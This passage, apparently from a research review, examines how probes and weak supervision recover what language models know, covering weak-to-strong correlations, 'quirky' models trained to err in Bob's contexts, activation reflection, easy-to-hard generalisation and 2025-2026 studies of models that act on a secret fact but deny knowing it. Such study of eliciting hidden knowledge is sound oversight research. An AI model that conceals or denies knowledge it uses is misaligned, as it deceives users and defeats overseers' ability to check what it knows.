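| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.45 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.47 |

According to the paper, probe accuracy predicts weak-to-strong performance substantially better than the loss does. This is clearly true for Pythia, but the two are much closer for OLMo, where the loss has a marginally higher $R^2$ on helpfulness and a stronger rank correlation on harmlessness.

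The correlations are also easy to overinterpret, because nearly everything about a model improves early in pretraining, so any two measures of quality will tend to rise together. A stricter test would check whether a checkpoint with an unusually good probe score for its stage of training also produces an unusually good student, or whether the correlation holds among later checkpoints, where both curves have levelled off.

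A bigger problem is that the paper describes its students in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, accuracy was measured with a linear head on a frozen backbone. According to the appendix, the models were fine-tuned, and the learning rate listed there is more typical of fine-tuning than of probing. If the backbone was frozen, each student was itself a weak-label probe. The correlation would then compare two linear readouts of the same model, one trained with true labels and one with weak labels, and we would expect their accuracies to rise together. If the students were fine-tuned, the result is more interesting, because it would mean that a linear probe's accuracy before fine-tuning helps to predict the model's accuracy afterward.

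### Whether pretraining is necessary

The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that the gain requires pretraining. In its theoretical setup, the true answer is $f(v_*\cdot x)$, where $v_*$ is a single direction in $d$ dimensions and $f$ has no linear or quadratic trend that would reveal $v_*$. The student has to find $v_*$. The paper adapts an earlier result to show that a student starting from a random direction makes essentially no progress, even with true labels, when the number of examples grows in proportion to $d$.

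Pretraining enters as a method for finding the direction in which the inputs vary most, not as a ready-made subspace like the one that Awano and Suzuki assume. If the direction of greatest variance overlaps enough with $v_*$, the student starts in a region where the pull towards the truth outweighs the supervisor's bias. After $T$ steps its expected squared distance from $v_*$ is at most

$$r^T\,(2-2\tau)+(1-r^T)\Big(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\Big),\qquad r=1-\frac{\delta\mu}{d}$$

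plus a term that vanishes as $d$ grows. Here $\tau$ is the overlap at the edge of the region, $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss curves around the truth, $\delta$ sets the step size, $G$ bounds the noise in the gradients and $\phi$ bounds the bias that the supervisor adds to them. As training continues, $r^T$ shrinks and the bound moves from its starting value to a floor. The floor rises with the square of the supervisor's bias, so more training can't remove it.

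The region that the proof guarantees is tiny, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around the truth in the paper's three examples, though in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees. In one simulation with 200 dimensions and a supervisor with an overlap of 0.5, a student that started at 0.1 never beat the supervisor, while students that started at 0.7 or more ended well ahead of it. But those students were already closer to the truth than their supervisor before training on any weak labels. A different simulation gives better evidence that a student can overtake its supervisor, because a student with an initial alignment of about 0.4 began behind the supervisor and passed it when the learning rate was right.

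Gains in networks with random features appear to contradict the claim that pretraining is necessary. According to the paper, those results show what size, early stopping or regularisation can achieve in particular mathematical settings, while its own claim concerns language models. The results and the claim are compatible, but only because the paper's theory assumes a target that is very hard to find from a random start. For easier targets, the theory doesn't rule out a gain without pretraining. The experimental evidence that pretraining is necessary comes from two related preference tasks.

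### Models trained to give wrong answers

Probing a model when its output is wrong is a stronger test of whether it has computed the answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) created models for this test by fine-tuning eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The training answers were correct when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and followed a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum as correct when its first digit is one too high.

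They then trained linear probes on Alice's questions only and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had merely learned to predict the model's output should give Bob's wrong answers. In the hardest version, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes with a version of PGR based on AUC. The floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87.

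| Linear probe | PGR, Alice to Bob | PGR, Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference in means, last token | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The difference-in-means probe uses the direction from the average activation of false examples to that of true ones. A contrast-pair probe uses two sets of activations for each question, one with each possible answer attached. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, so most of the information about the correct answer could still be decoded in contexts where the model gave wrong answers.

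Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to matching the model's output, which is a problem for studies that probe only the final layer. Mallen and colleagues suggest choosing the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance, on the kind of data it was trained on, is at least 95% of the best layer's. A researcher with only weak labels could apply the same rule using held-out weak labels, but a layer could then also score well by representing the supervisor's mistakes.

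To control for luck, they also drew ten million random directions, using Alice's easy questions only to decide which end of each meant "true". Directions that separated true from false reasonably well were fairly common, so a modest AUC from a single probe is weak evidence that training found anything special.

Probes could also read Bob's answers. When trained on his labels in his contexts, they still tracked those labels in Alice's contexts, where the model answered correctly. So the same activations encoded both the correct answers and Bob's systematic mistakes, and the training labels determined which the probe found. This is a problem for weak labels, because a supervisor who makes Bob's mistakes would lead the probe to the direction that encodes Bob's answers, even though the correct answers are just as available.

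The experiment supports the claim that a model can compute a correct answer and not use it. It is weaker evidence about what pretraining provides, because the researchers had fine-tuned each model on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The fine-tuning method also affected the results, with the last-token logistic probe recovering 68% of the gap after LoRA and 63% after full fine-tuning. The probes were trained on correct labels, so their supervision, though narrow, didn't contain the errors that weak labels do.

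### Whether the model uses the direction

To find out whether a direction influences the output, a researcher can change the activations along it and let the model continue. Mallen and colleagues replaced each activation vector $h$ with its mirror image:

$$h'=h-2\,\langle h-\mu_h,\,w\rangle\,w$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_h$ is the average activation. An activation that lies 1.5 units from the average towards "true" ends up 1.5 units towards "false", and everything at right angles to $w$ stays the same.

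Difference-in-means directions affected the output far more than logistic directions did, although they were often worse at classifying examples like their training examples. A small example shows how a direction can classify more accurately but affect the output less. Suppose a layer has two entries, $y+n$ and $n$, where $y$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $n$ is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives $y$ exactly, so an accurate probe uses the direction $(1,-1)$. The averages for true and false statements differ only in the first entry, so the difference in means points along $(1,0)$.

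Suppose the model's later layers use only the first entry. Reflecting the activation along $(1,0)$ changes that entry to $-y-n$, which tends to reverse the output. Reflecting along $(1,-1)$ changes it to $n$, so the later layers receive only noise. The perfect probe shows that the activation contains the information, but the probe's direction isn't the one the later layers use.

The interventions had relatively small effects in the middle layers, although difference-in-means probes generalised best there. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network may process altered activations poorly. In early layers, reflecting along any probe's direction had erratic effects, probably for the same reason. A failed intervention is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use a direction. A successful intervention needs to be compared with interventions along random directions, because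 any large disturbance can change an answer.

To test a weak-label probe, one would reflect the strong model's activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's prompted answers reverse. The most informative questions are those the supervisor got wrong and the strong model gets right. If the answers reverse on those questions too, the direction probably tracks something closer to the truth than the supervisor's rule. If they reverse only where the supervisor was right, the probe may have found a shortcut that both models share.

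### From easy questions to hard ones

A weak supervisor is usually more reliable on easy questions, so it matters whether a direction learned from easy questions also works on hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this on school science, college-level science and mathematics, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. They used seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, the number of reasoning steps and how difficult the question was for other models. Their main model was Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters.

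Their linear probes gave each multiple-choice option a score $w\cdot z$, where $z$ is the last-token activation for the question with that option attached, and chose the highest. They trained on only 160 questions so that enough hard ones remained for testing. To compare easy and hard training data, they used the share

$$\frac{\text{easy}-\text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard}-\text{unsupervised}}$$

in which each term is accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on nothing. If a model scores 40% without training, 52% after easy questions and 55% after hard ones, the share is 12/15, or 80%.

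With solved examples in the prompt, the share was between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues report similar results for linear probes and for a form of LoRA. They also checked whether the examples only taught the answer format. Trivial examples in the same format gave different results from real easy questions, so the format alone didn't explain the effect.

Two further experiments used probes directly. In one, labelling a hard question cost twice as much as labelling an easy one. For the same budget, training on easy questions more often gave better accuracy on hard questions than training on hard ones did. In the other, hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. On the science and mathematics questions, probes trained on high-school questions with 10% of the labels wrong were more accurate on college questions than probes trained on college questions with 20% wrong.

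That second experiment is the closest to training with weak labels. It suggests that a probe could do well by learning only from questions the supervisor probably got right. But the experiment generated wrong labels using only an assumed error rate, whereas a weak supervisor's mistakes on easy questions may follow a rule that the probe can learn.

The baseline also matters. PGR starts from the weak supervisor's accuracy, whereas this measure starts from the strong model's accuracy without any training. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because a strong model can greatly outperform a trained weak one before training on any labels. So a weak-label probe can be more accurate than its supervisor but no more accurate than the strong model's direct answers. In that case, the direct answers are better evidence of competence than the probe, because they show the model using its knowledge.

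On college science questions, prompting recovered only 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The experiments with Bob and with easy questions used models from 2023 or earlier, so they are best treated as historical results. More recent work on hidden knowledge often starts by giving a model a secret that the researchers already know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a particular word without ever stating it. They recovered the word both by ordinary questioning and by methods that read the model's internal activations.

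A later and larger test, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), used three families of models that act on a fact but deny knowing it. One model, for instance, gives replies suited to a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. The model's behaviour shows that it uses the knowledge, which a probe's score alone can't establish. The best methods in every setting worked without access to the activations. In these methods, the beginning of a reply was written for the model, and its continuation revealed the secret. Reading the activations therefore isn't always the best way to find out what a model knows, even when the model certainly has the knowledge.

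*MechELK* (2026) adds an intervention step to the search for hidden knowledge. It locates activations that seem to carry an answer, changes them to separate real knowledge from chance correlations, and then steers the model towards stating the answer. It reports success in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. Interpreting this figure also requires the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the method contradicts a correct output. On yes-or-no questions, a method that always contradicted the model would find the right answer every time the model was wrong, but its false-alarm rate would be 100%.

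Other researchers have replaced the linear probe with much more powerful readouts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, and cites two methods that train separate decoders to interpret activations. Like other nonlinear readouts, these systems may compute the answer themselves, so controls with arbitrary answers and untrained networks matter even more for them than for a linear probe.
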